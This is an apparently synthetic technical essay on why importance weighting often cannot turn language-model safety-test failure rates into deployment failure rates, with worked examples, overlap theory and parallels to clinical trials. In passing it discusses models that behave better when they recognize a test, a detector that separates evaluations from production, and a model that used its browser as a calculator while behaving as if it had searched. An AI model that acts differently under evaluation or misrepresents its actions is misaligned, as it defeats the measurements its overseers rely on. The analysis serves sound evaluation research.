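# When lab safety evaluations cannot be reweighted to predict deployment behavior

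## From a failure rate in testing to a failure rate in use

Before a company releases a large language model, it runs the model on test prompts and measures the failure rate, which is how often the responses break its safety rules. The company and its regulators usually want to know the failure rate in use, which is the share of real interactions in which the model will misbehave. The two rates can differ by a factor of hundreds because the prompts in a safety test have little in common with the messages that users send. Importance weighting, a standard statistical tool for this kind of mismatch, gives each test result more or less weight so that the mix of inputs in the test matches the mix in use. It works only if the test includes some of every kind of input that occurs in use, and most safety tests do not.

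An input x is a user's message together with any conversation before it. The evaluation distribution, q(x), is how often x appears in the test, and the deployment distribution, p(x), is how often it appears in real use, also called deployment traffic. The failure rate, r(x), is the probability that the model misbehaves when given x. The deployment rate is the average of r(x) over p.

r(x) is a probability because a language model draws its responses partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Published figures do not always respect this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines a model card in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts disrupted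 the model in only about half of its samples. The card gives a rate per prompt. Users receive responses, and the rate per response cannot be worked out from what Anthropic published.

### What lab evaluations measure

The simplest lab evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. AdvBench, which is widely cited, has 520 adversarial requests. In red-teaming, people or other models search for prompts that make the model fail. Developers also select hard prompts from real use. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts sets consist of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

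OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, includes all of these and states that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average production traffic. One of its red-teaming measures is even further from a failure rate in use. An attacker model gets a budget of n attempts, and the tested model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing each attempt would fail a budget of 100 attempts about 63% of the time, so the reported figure depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed.

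The same model can therefore have many failure rates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmful help on 5.33% of single harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), and on 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt. On suicide and self-harm, again without a system prompt, it failed on 0.7% of single risky messages and in 40% of long conversations with a simulated user. The last two figures come from different grading rules, and a conversation offers more chances to fail than a single reply, but the gap is too wide to treat either one as the model's single failure rate.

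OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both test and production failure rates for GPT-5.4. The model produced disallowed harassment 21.0% of the time on Challenging Prompts, but in only 63.4 per 100,000 of its turns in production, a rate about 330 times lower. This ratio varies widely by category. The test rate was about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violent content. As a result, violent content was more common than sexual content in the test (16.9% against 6.7%) but much rarer in production (13.7 against 110.2 per 100,000). For extremism, the test recorded no failures, while production traffic had 4.6 per 100,000. A test made of hard prompts therefore usually overstates the deployment rate, but its result can't be treated as a safe upper limit on that rate.

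### The reweighting identity

If the trouble is the mix of inputs, one can try to correct the mix. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns an average over deployment into an average over the test:

$$E_p[r(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = E_q\!\left[r(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. To use the identity, an evaluator scores each test response 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplies each score by its prompt's weight, and averages the results over the whole test. A kind of input that makes up 2% of the test and 9% of traffic has a weight of 4.5, so each failure on it counts 4.5 times.

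The algebra is trivial, and the difficulty is entirely in meeting three conditions. One is overlap, which statisticians call positivity. It requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, since otherwise the weight divides by zero. A gap does no harm where the model never fails, but nobody can know that it never fails there without testing. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in one region of inputs, which holds almost none of the test and almost all of deployment. The test will probably find no failures, while the model fails nearly every time in use. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate.

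Stable behavior requires the model to fail equally often on the same input in testing and in deployment, so that r(x) is the same function on both sides of the equation. Anthropic's figures show that changing the system prompt alone can violate this requirement. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better because of it violates it too. "Failure" must also mean the same thing throughout. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 on harmless requests, but it counts unnecessary refusals there, so those results cannot fill in a missing rate of harmful answers.

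The evaluator must also know the deployment distribution, which does not exist for a new model before its release. A developer can substitute the previous model's traffic, though Williams and colleagues point out that new applications, new tools, world events and the time of year all change the mix of traffic. Outsiders seldom have access even to the previous model's traffic. No one can write down p(x) for free text either, so in practice evaluators estimate the weights from samples of test prompts and traffic.

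### The parallel with clinical trials

Medicine has worked on the same problem for longer. A randomized trial measures a treatment's effect on its participants, but a doctor wants to know its effect on other patients. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, describe how the two groups come to differ. Investigators set eligibility criteria, invite some of the eligible people, and enroll those who agree. Each step can change the mix of ages or disease severity.

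Inclusion in the test corresponds to participation in a trial. Whoever builds a benchmark decides what kind of prompt qualifies, gathers some, and may keep only those that an earlier model got wrong. Trial researchers have characteristics and outcomes for participants but only characteristics for everyone else. Similarly, a developer has prompts and graded responses from the test but only prompts from traffic, because the new model has not yet answered them. Dahabreh and colleagues weight each participant by the inverse odds of taking part given their characteristics, which equals the importance weight up to a constant factor.

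Their conditions also carry over. Positivity of trial participation is overlap, and stable behavior corresponds to two of their assumptions. The first is that trial participation has no effect of its own on outcomes, as it would if patients changed their habits because someone was watching (a Hawthorne effect). For cases where this assumption fails, *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) indexes each patient's outcome by trial participation as well as by treatment. A model that acts differently under test would likewise need two failure rates for every input. The second assumption, exchangeability, is that participants and non-participants with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues call it strong and untestable.

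Exchangeability matters for language models because hardly any two conversations are identical, so evaluators have to group inputs into kinds. Behavior is stable if test prompts of each kind fail as often, on average, as deployment inputs of that kind. When the kinds are broad, overlap is easy to achieve, but this equality is hard to believe. Sometimes a broad kind is harmless. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial confined to certain places, whose result can still apply elsewhere if location has no bearing on the outcome once other characteristics are taken into account. Similarly, a test in English could be used for French traffic if language has no bearing on the failure rate once other characteristics of the inputs are taken into account.

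Challenging Prompts are much harder to reweight. OpenAI chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so even within the "harassment" category they are likely to cause more failures than typical harassment-related messages. Reweighting by category would not correct for this. It would be like running a drug trial only on patients who had reacted badly to a similar drug, then adjusting the results for age.

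The parallel is also imperfect because trials usually estimate a difference between two treatments, while a deployment rate is an average outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues show that carrying over the average outcome under either treatment to a new population requires a stronger assumption than carrying over the difference between them.

The correction works when its conditions hold. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) simulates an experiment on whether AI help improves code review. Inexperienced reviewers gained more from the help and were more likely to take part. Across 50 runs, each with about 175 participants drawn from 1,000 people, the unweighted comparison greatly overstated the average benefit. The reweighted estimates centered near the true value, though with a wide spread.

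### Structural and practical lack of overlap

Overlap can fail in two ways, which have different remedies. A structural lack of overlap means that an input cannot occur in the test at all. A practical lack means that it can occur but rarely does, so a given test contains few or no examples. *Positivity* (2022) calls these deterministic and stochastic. It describes the structural problem as one of identifiability, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would give the answer, and the practical problem as one of estimability, meaning that this sample is not enough to give it.

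*Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (2024) notes that strict eligibility criteria are a common structural cause of missing subgroups in medical trials. A trial that bars a subgroup provides no information about it, however many people enroll. Frattini and colleagues state that if a group has no chance of entering the sample, no statistical method can recover the effect in that group.

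A benchmark of harmful requests excludes subgroups in this way, since it leaves out ordinary requests such as help with a spreadsheet. Other barriers don't come from the benchmark author's choices. When a model works as an agent, sending network requests and editing files, what it sees next depends on live systems. Williams and colleagues explain that developers cannot run an unreleased model on those systems to see how it behaves, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

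Practical gaps occur when a test has too few prompts to include rare inputs. If borderline questions make up 2% of the pool from which an evaluator draws prompts, a test of 100 prompts will miss them entirely about 13% of the time, and a test of 1,000 almost never will. Rarer events require far larger samples. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million. An evaluator can draw more inputs, or oversample the rare kind and correct for it with the weights.

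Even a large dataset can have too few observations of the cases a question depends on. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* used a large New Zealand cohort to study what would happen if everyone who did not attend religious services began attending. Only 2–3% of non-attenders start monthly attendance in a given year, so the data could not support an answer.

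### An example with four kinds of input

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) raises two practical questions about any trial that leaves people out: which members of the target population the trial cannot support conclusions about, and what proportion they make up. A hypothetical safety test shows how much the answers can matter.

Of the test's 1,000 prompts, 800 are plain harmful requests, such as a direct demand for instructions to hurt someone, 180 hide such a demand in a story or a code, and 20 are borderline questions on sensitive subjects that people often have good reason to ask about. The test has no ordinary tasks, such as editing a letter. Suppose we know what share of deployment prompts each kind makes up, and that the failure rate for each kind is the same in deployment as in testing.

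| Kind of input | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of deployment | Importance weight | Contribution to deployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.00625 | 0.005 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 180 | 18 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Borderline questions | 20 | 1 | 5% | 9% | 4.5 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary tasks | 0 | none observed | unknown | 90% | undefined | unknown |

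The raw test rate is 27 failures in 1,000, or 2.7%. Two-thirds of those failures come from disguised requests, which make up one message in 200 in deployment. After reweighting, the three tested kinds of message contribute 0.505 percentage points to the deployment rate, and 0.45 points of that come from a single failed response to a borderline question.

It would be easy to report 0.505% as the deployment rate. A program that multiplies each test result by its weight and takes the average will return exactly that figure, with no error message, because no row of the test data has a zero in the denominator. The ordinary tasks are simply absent, and the calculation treats their failure rate as zero. The weights themselves give a clue: over the 1,000 prompts they average 0.1, where full overlap would make them average 1. The tested kinds are the covered traffic, 10% of the total. For the other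 90% the identity gives no information, and the most that anyone can write is

$$\text{deployment rate} = 0.505\% + 0.9 \times r(\text{ordinary tasks})$$

The deployment failure rate is 0.514% if the model fails on one ordinary task in 10,000, and 5.005% if it fails on one in 20. The test results, 27 failures and 973 passes, give a raw failure rate of 2.7% and are equally compatible with both deployment rates.

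Ordinary tasks can also produce failures. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000 turns, more than half the rate of harassment. A harmless question that involves some arithmetic can trigger the behavior.

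## How importance weights for prompts are computed

The four-kind example assumed that the shares of deployment traffic were known. In practice, an evaluator must estimate how much each test prompt should count by comparing the test prompts with a sample of user messages. The evaluator can do this by sorting prompts into categories or by training a classifier.

### Weighting by category

Post-stratification comes from survey research, where it corrects a poll that reached, say, too many retired people. The evaluator fixes a list of categories, ideally before seeing any results, and sorts both pools by the same rules. A labeler who is stricter with one pool would create a difference in shares that does not exist. For each category k, the evaluator then computes its share of traffic, p<sub>k</sub>, its share of the test, q<sub>k</sub>, and the failure rate among its test prompts, r<sub>k</sub>.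 The estimate is

$$\text{deployment rate} \approx \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

This equals the average test result when every prompt in category k has the weight p<sub>k</sub>/q<sub>k</sub>.

The test shares cancel out of the sum, so the proportions of prompts in the benchmark do not matter, provided each category has enough of them. Twenty borderline questions are too few, because one failure in 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the failure rate. This category could therefore add from 0.01 to 2.2 percentage points to the deployment failure rate.

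Evaluators often choose the traffic shares instead of measuring them. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines accuracy on four benchmarks, with weights of 0.40 and 0.30 for two sets of math problems, 0.20 for science questions and 0.10 for a test of truthfulness. It presents the total as illustrative and reports how the results change under other weights. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares four routers, which are programs that decide which model should handle a request. It reports their success rates under several traffic mixes and notes that the leading router can change with the mix. A score with chosen weights gives the success rate for traffic with that mix, provided that each benchmark is a fair sample of its kind of work. This assumption is the stable-behavior condition applied to very broad categories.

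### Weighting with a classifier

Categories discard most of what a prompt contains. The second method can use the whole text, by asking how easily a program can tell which pool a prompt came from. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Combine the two pools and label each item with its origin.
2. Train a classifier that outputs a probability of each origin.
3. Convert that probability into a density ratio, which is the importance weight under another name.

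For text, evaluators usually first use a neural network to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.

Let e(x) be the probability that prompt x came from the test. If the two pools are the same size, Bayes' rule gives

$$e(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x)+p(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A prompt equally likely to have come from either pool has e(x) = 0.5 and a weight of 1. If the pools differ in size, the evaluator multiplies the weight by the number of test prompts divided by the number of deployment prompts. Deployment prompts usually far outnumber test prompts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that resampling to even out the pools does not change the final ratio, as long as the formula uses the new proportions.

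The derivation assumes overlap. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) uses the same construction and states this requirement explicitly. The procedure does not enforce overlap, because the classifier returns a finite weight for every test prompt even if the test lacks whole kinds of deployment traffic.

A more accurate classifier produces more extreme weights. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 test prompts into two groups, "looks like a test" and "looks like traffic", and is right 60% of the time on each pool. It puts 600 test prompts in the first group, with e = 0.6 and a weight of 0.67, and 400 in the second, with e = 0.4 and a weight of 1.5. If it is right 99% of the time instead, the first group has 990 test prompts with a weight of about 0.01 each, and the second has 10 with a weight of 99 each. Those 10 prompts carry 99% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which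 is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision, is also about 10.

If test prompts and traffic are very different, the true weights are extreme, and an accurate classifier will reproduce them. A poor classifier gives milder weights only because it misses part of the mismatch. For example, a classifier that always outputs 50% gives every prompt a weight of 1, so the reweighted rate equals the raw test rate.

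Extreme weights are also hard to estimate. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023), a particle physics paper, writes the density ratio as the exponential of the classifier's log-odds, so modest errors in the log-odds become large errors in the weight. Lowering e(x) from 0.01 to 0.001 barely affects the classifier's accuracy but raises the weight from 99 to 999.

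The estimate can fail completely when samples are finite. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centered at m and the other at −m. The true ratio at x is exp(2mx), which is finite everywhere. But if m is 3 and each sample has 100 points, there is about a three in four chance that every point falls on the same side of zero as the center of its distribution. A classifier can then separate the samples perfectly, so its best fit is an infinitely steep boundary, and the estimated weights go to zero or infinity.

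Adding more data is an inefficient way to fix this problem, which *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls the density-chasm problem. In a one-dimensional example, the paper finds that increasing the sample size exponentially reduces error only linearly. It replaces the single easy classification with a series of harder ones. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that the series introduces its own errors, and instead uses a single harder problem with several classes. These methods can improve the estimate of a ratio that is large but finite, but they can't help where the test has no prompts.

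### Detail against overlap

Both methods require deciding how finely to describe an input. A more detailed description makes stable behavior more plausible, because inputs that match on many features are more likely to cause failures at the same rate. But it also makes overlap less plausible, because fewer inputs match on every feature. The answer in the four-kind example is different at each level of detail.

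| Description of an input | Traffic covered | Estimated deployment rate | What stable behavior then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A prompt" | 100% | 2.7% | The model fails as often on an average user message as on an average test prompt |
| Plain harmful, disguised harmful, or other | 100% | 5.005% | The model fails as often on ordinary tasks as on borderline questions |
| The four kinds | 10% | 0.505% plus an unknown amount | The model fails as often on each kind in use as in the test |
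| The exact text | Almost none | None | The model fails as often on identical text in use as in the test |

If the evaluator describes every input only as "a prompt", that category makes up 100% of the test and 100% of traffic. Overlap is perfect, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the raw test rate of 2.7%, which mostly reflects how many disguised requests the benchmark's author decided to include. Overlap diagnostics would not detect this problem. The estimate now depends entirely on the assumption of stable behavior, which with only one category amounts to assuming that the test rate equals the deployment rate, and that is the claim in question.

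The second row is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. Merging ordinary tasks with borderline questions gives a category with 20 test prompts, one failure and 99% of traffic. This hides the gap in coverage and raises the estimate to ten times the 0.505% that the tested kinds contribute. The increase comes from applying the failure rate of borderline questions to ordinary tasks, such as letters and spreadsheets, that were not tested.

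Reweighting can make estimates worse when inputs with the same description lead to different outcomes in the old and new data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional classifier that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They used importance weights to estimate its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on new data. When only the mix of customers had changed, weighting gave an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. The researchers then simulated a database fault that recorded many active customers as inactive, so "zero activity" no longer meant the same thing in the old and new data. In that case, weighting gave an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change.

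A description of a prompt only needs to include features related to the model's failures. Leest and colleagues note that evaluators can build weights from slices of the data that are relevant to the model's errors, without estimating a ratio over every feature. For a safety test, evaluators might define these slices by whether a request is harmful, whether it is disguised, and how long the conversation has run, but not by spelling. To choose the slices, they need some prior knowledge of what makes the model fail, which for a new model comes mostly from older models.

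### Overlap in many dimensions

The conflict gets worse as descriptions get longer. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* for medical and social research, where the two groups are treated and untreated people. Researchers in these fields like to record many characteristics, or covariates, because adjusting for more of them makes the groups more comparable. But the more they record, the easier it is to tell from the covariates which group a person belongs to. In safety evaluations, the two groups are test prompts and deployment prompts, and the covariates are the numbers in an embedding.

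The theorem concerns strict overlap, which requires e(x) to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. With pools of equal size, η = 0.1 keeps every weight between 1/9 and 9, and η = 0.01 keeps it between 1/99 and 99. Let d be the number of covariates, and let μ<sub>p,k</sub> and μ<sub>q,k</sub> be the averages of covariate k in deployment and in the test. Strict overlap then implies

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\mu_{p,k}-\mu_{q,k}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

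where λ measures how correlated the covariates are. Precisely, it is the variance along the direction in which the inputs vary most, taken from whichever group has the smaller value. The term with η does not depend on d. Unless λ grows in proportion to d, the right side shrinks toward zero as covariates are added, and the two groups' averages must on average move together. The result describes the distributions themselves, so collecting more prompts does not loosen it.

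Embeddings often have 768 coordinates. If the coordinates were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, λ would be 1, and the average gap between test and traffic could be at most 0.10 standard deviations for η = 0.1, or 0.36 for η = 0.01. Such small gaps matter because they add up. If 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates each have a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, a classifier that sees one coordinate is right 52% of the time, but the best classifier that sees all of them is right about 92% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time, so 92% accuracy rules out η = 0.1.

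Evaluators can check how large the weights must be by training a classifier to tell deployment prompts from test prompts. If it is right 99% of the time on fresh prompts, drawn equally from both pools, then the prompts it labels as deployment include at least 98% of traffic and at most 2% of the test. Any test prompts with that label must have an average weight of at least 49.

Reweighting a test toward deployment needs only one of the two conditions in strict overlap, because attacks that no user sends get a weight of zero. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of the same paper, make the equivalent point about estimating an effect for only one of the two groups. Dropping the other condition barely changes the limits of 0.10 and 0.36.

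Gaps that small seem unlikely, because benchmark prompts differ from ordinary messages in topic, length, tone and format, and embeddings reflect all of these differences. Kaur found benchmark prompts over three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. The theorem allows larger gaps when coordinates are correlated, as they are in real embeddings. If all the variation in 768 coordinates were spread evenly over just 15 directions, the limit for η = 0.1 would rise from 0.10 to about 0.69 standard deviations. An evaluator can also compress the embeddings to 15 numbers. Either way, overlap improves because the embeddings contain less independent detail. Comparing prompts cannot show whether the discarded detail affects failures.

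If an evaluator builds the test by sampling real traffic at random within each category, e(x) depends only on the category, however long the text is. D'Amour and colleagues show that when e(x) depends only on a summary of the covariates, such as the category here, overlap in that summary guarantees overlap in the full set. The evaluator can then weight correctly by category, without a classifier. However, developers do not build public safety benchmarks this way.

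### Three recent applications to language models

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimate how a model's accuracy varies with a simple property, such as the difficulty of a question, when only a few questions have human-checked answers. They use auxiliary signals, such as another model's grades, to reduce the noise. One extension gives a deployment-weighted score whose importance weights depend only on that coarse property. The supporting theorem assumes that these weights are known and bounded, and that behavior is stable at each value of the property. The theory does not cover smoothing directly over high-dimensional embeddings. The researchers tested their main method on eight benchmarks but ran no experiment on the deployment-weighted score, so there is no evidence of how that score performs, whether overlap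 is good or poor.

Their score divides by the sum of the weights, as many weighted estimates do. Without full overlap, the result is an estimate of the failure rate for only the traffic that the evaluation covers. In the example with four kinds of prompts, the weights average 0.1, so dividing by that average turns 0.505% into 5.05%. This is the correct failure rate for the covered tenth of traffic, but readers could easily mistake it for the rate over all traffic.

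In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's score on one coding benchmark from its results on another. They used four CodeLlama models and two pools of problems, 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 992 from HumanEval and its variant EvoEval. They embedded each prompt, fitted a neural density model to each pool, and used the ratio of the two densities as the prompt's weight. They capped the weights at the 90th percentile to limit extreme values. The predictions were off by about 1.1 percentage points on average for CodeBLEU, which scores how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. The errors were about 2 points for the share of problems solved on the first attempt, which they measured on only one model.

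These errors are small, but the task was probably easy. Ordinary linear regression, one of the paper's baselines, missed by 1.7 points on average, and its errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign. This would happen if the regression had predicted that the second benchmark's average score would equal the first's. If so, the two averages were only 0.5 to 3.4 points apart, and importance weighting improved on no adjustment by well under a point. The choice of density model mattered far more, since the weighted predictions missed by around 30 points with Gaussian mixtures, a standard alternative.

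Shi and colleagues assume overlap and acknowledge that it is hard to satisfy across different domains or languages. They describe their two benchmarks as "largely consistent coding scenarios" and leave cases with minimal overlap to future work. Their results therefore don't show that the method could estimate the failure rate in ordinary conversation from the failure rate on red-team prompts.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, came closest to testing weak overlap. They estimate the average rating that people would give a system's responses in deployment, when the human ratings available come from a different mix of raters and conversations. Besides weights, they use simulated raters, meaning a language model prompted to rate as a person of a given age, race or other background would. These ratings help to train a model that predicts the human ones.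 Applied to failure rates, with r̂(x) as the predicted failure rate and y as the observed result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), their estimator is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{\text{traffic}} \hat r(x)}_{\text{average prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{\text{test}} w(x)\,\bigl(y-\hat r(x)\bigr)}_{\text{weighted correction}}$$

where n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>q</sub> are the numbers of deployment and test prompts and w(x) is the estimated weight. If the predictions are right, the errors in the second term average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term removes whatever bias the predictions have. The estimator is called doubly robust because either one is enough. Guerdan and colleagues also learn the weights in a single step, which they found more reliable than dividing one estimated quantity by another.

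They ran three sets of simulations. The first used fully synthetic data. The second used PRISM, a collection of real conversations, to estimate ratings for users given no guidance from those for users asked to raise controversial topics, with GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. The third used human safety ratings from the DICES dataset to estimate ratings for conversations with several types of harm from those for conversations with one. The doubly robust method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 100% of synthetic runs, 93% of PRISM runs and 86% of DICES runs, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% for plain weighting. On PRISM, where ratings ran from 1 to 100, plain weighting was off by an average of 25.5 points, while the unadjusted average was off by only 1.3.

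In both sets of real conversations, plain weighting was worse than no weighting. Two choices by Guerdan and colleagues also helped the better method by increasing the overlap between test and deployment conversations. They compressed the text embeddings to 15 dimensions, and they varied the size of the shift by changing how many deployment conversations they mixed into the test sample. Coverage remained good at moderate shifts. Their theory requires a finite density ratio, so it excludes deployment traffic that has no counterpart in the test.

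The four-kind example shows how the estimator would handle such traffic. Suppose the prediction model, fitted without any responses to ordinary tasks, assigns every input a failure rate of 2%. The weighted correction fixes the predictions for the three tested kinds, which then contribute the correct 0.505 percentage points. It cannot correct the prediction for ordinary tasks, because the test contains no prompts of that kind. Ordinary tasks make up 90% of the traffic, so they contribute 90% of 2%, or 1.8 points. The estimate is therefore 2.305%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the model's untested prediction for ordinary tasks.

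## How little test prompts and real traffic overlap

The traffic shares in the four-kind example were invented. Few measurements compare real tests with real traffic, but those that exist suggest that the two have very little in common.

### Why tests and traffic diverge

Most prompts get into a safety test because someone expects them to cause a failure. Red-teamers write prompts for that purpose, and OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts around cases that its existing models did not handle well. Hard prompts give developers more failures to study than a random sample of traffic would. At GPT-5.4's production rate for violent content, a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain no example about 87% of the time. However, a test built from hard prompts does not resemble real traffic.

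Inputs in real use also contain more than a single message. OpenAI's older standard test set had little back-and-forth, but OpenAI describes the set it built from production data as "highly multiturn" in the GPT-5 system card. A chatbot with memory may also draw on notes from earlier conversations. For an agent, the input also includes the state of its tools. Williams and colleagues note that one agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls, which read or change files and systems outside the conversation. A test that copies the user's words but not those files gives the model a different input.

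Evaluators can't responsibly stage some situations with real users, such as a suicidal person talking to an untested model, so they simulate the user. Developers also have to imitate the live systems that agents work on, and Williams and colleagues note that an exact reconstruction can be practically infeasible. They report that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so an imitation in which every tool works leaves out one trigger of misbehavior.

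Attackers also keep inventing new inputs after a model's release, and a test completed before release cannot include techniques that nobody has thought of yet. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. A jailbreak classifier trained on the first month of data eventually became ineffective because the attacks had changed. The study also found that widely used jailbreaks mostly evolve gradually, so a test that evaluators keep updating should become outdated more slowly than one they leave alone.

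### Distances between benchmarks and user queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark with 400 prompts, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To compare the texts, Kaur converted each one into numbers in two ways, one based on its words and phrases and the other on a neural network's embeddings. Similarity scores computed this way are normally 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

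| Representation | Similarity within benchmarks | Similarity between benchmarks and user queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Neural embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

The two columns clearly differ, whereas they would be about equal if the benchmarks were random samples of user queries. This doesn't prove that overlap is missing, because five hundred recipe requests taken from real traffic would also resemble one another more than they resembled traffic as a whole. Average similarity shows that a test is narrow, but not whether each kind of user query has any counterpart in the test, which is what determines overlap.

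Kaur also measured distances between whole collections of texts. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that evaluators cannot work out what deployment looks like by combining the two benchmarks.

The comparison has an important limit, Kaur points out, because LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while deployment traffic also includes requests for harmful help and deliberate attacks, some of them in other languages, in code or framed as role-play. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. *Intent Laundering* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AdvBench and HarmBench are close to real attacks, since both are full of blunt phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even unskilled bad actors rarely use. But no one has yet measured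 the distance to real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such traffic, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

The queries were also only the first messages of their conversations, so the comparison leaves out any differences that come from longer conversations, memory or tools.

### How well a detector separates tests from traffic

Williams and colleagues tested more directly whether a program can tell evaluations from real use. They collected trajectories, which are full records of a model's interactions, from production conversations and a range of evaluations. All the trajectories came from GPT-5.2, so differences between models could not help identify the source. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 then classified each trajectory as production traffic or an evaluation.

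The evaluations covered six areas:

- scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own
- reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in how a task is scored
- SWE-Bench, a public test of software engineering
- AIME, a mathematics exam
- a private set of questions that OpenAI uses in its system cards
- a private OpenAI coding test

The detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories in each category as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.38% of production conversations.

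Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mislabeled came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Conversations of these two kinds are roughly where real traffic overlaps with these evaluations.

### What the detection rates imply about overlap

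The detection rates limit how much the two distributions can overlap. Williams and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but their published figures are enough to do so.

Each trajectory has a frequency in each of the two distributions, and the mass they share is the sum, over all trajectories, of the smaller frequency. It is 100% if the distributions are identical and zero if they have no trajectories in common. The detector's labels divide all trajectories into two groups, and the shared mass within each group cannot exceed the smaller of the two distributions' total frequencies in that group.

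| | Labeled as evaluation | Labeled as production |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluation trajectories | at least 98.9% | at most 1.1% |
| Share of production trajectories | 5.38% | 94.62% |
| Largest possible shared mass | 5.38% | 1.1% |

The shared mass is therefore at most 5.38% + 1.1%, or about 6.5%. Statisticians usually express this as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is that the detector says "evaluation", so

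$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\ge\; 0.989 - 0.0538 \;=\; 0.935, \qquad \sum_x \min\{p(x),q(x)\} \;=\; 1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; 0.065$$

where p and q are, for the moment, distributions of trajectories instead of inputs. A better detector could only lower the limit on shared mass. The limit also applies to any mixture of the six kinds of evaluation, because the detector recognized at least 98.9% of each. It does carry some sampling error, since both rates come from samples.

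When the shared mass is 6.5%, much more than 6.5% of traffic can still have counterparts in the test if a few test prompts have very large weights. In the four-kind example, the shared mass is 3%, made up of 0.5% from plain harmful requests, 0.5% from disguised ones and 2% from borderline questions. But the test covers 10% of traffic, because borderline questions make up a larger share of traffic than of the test.

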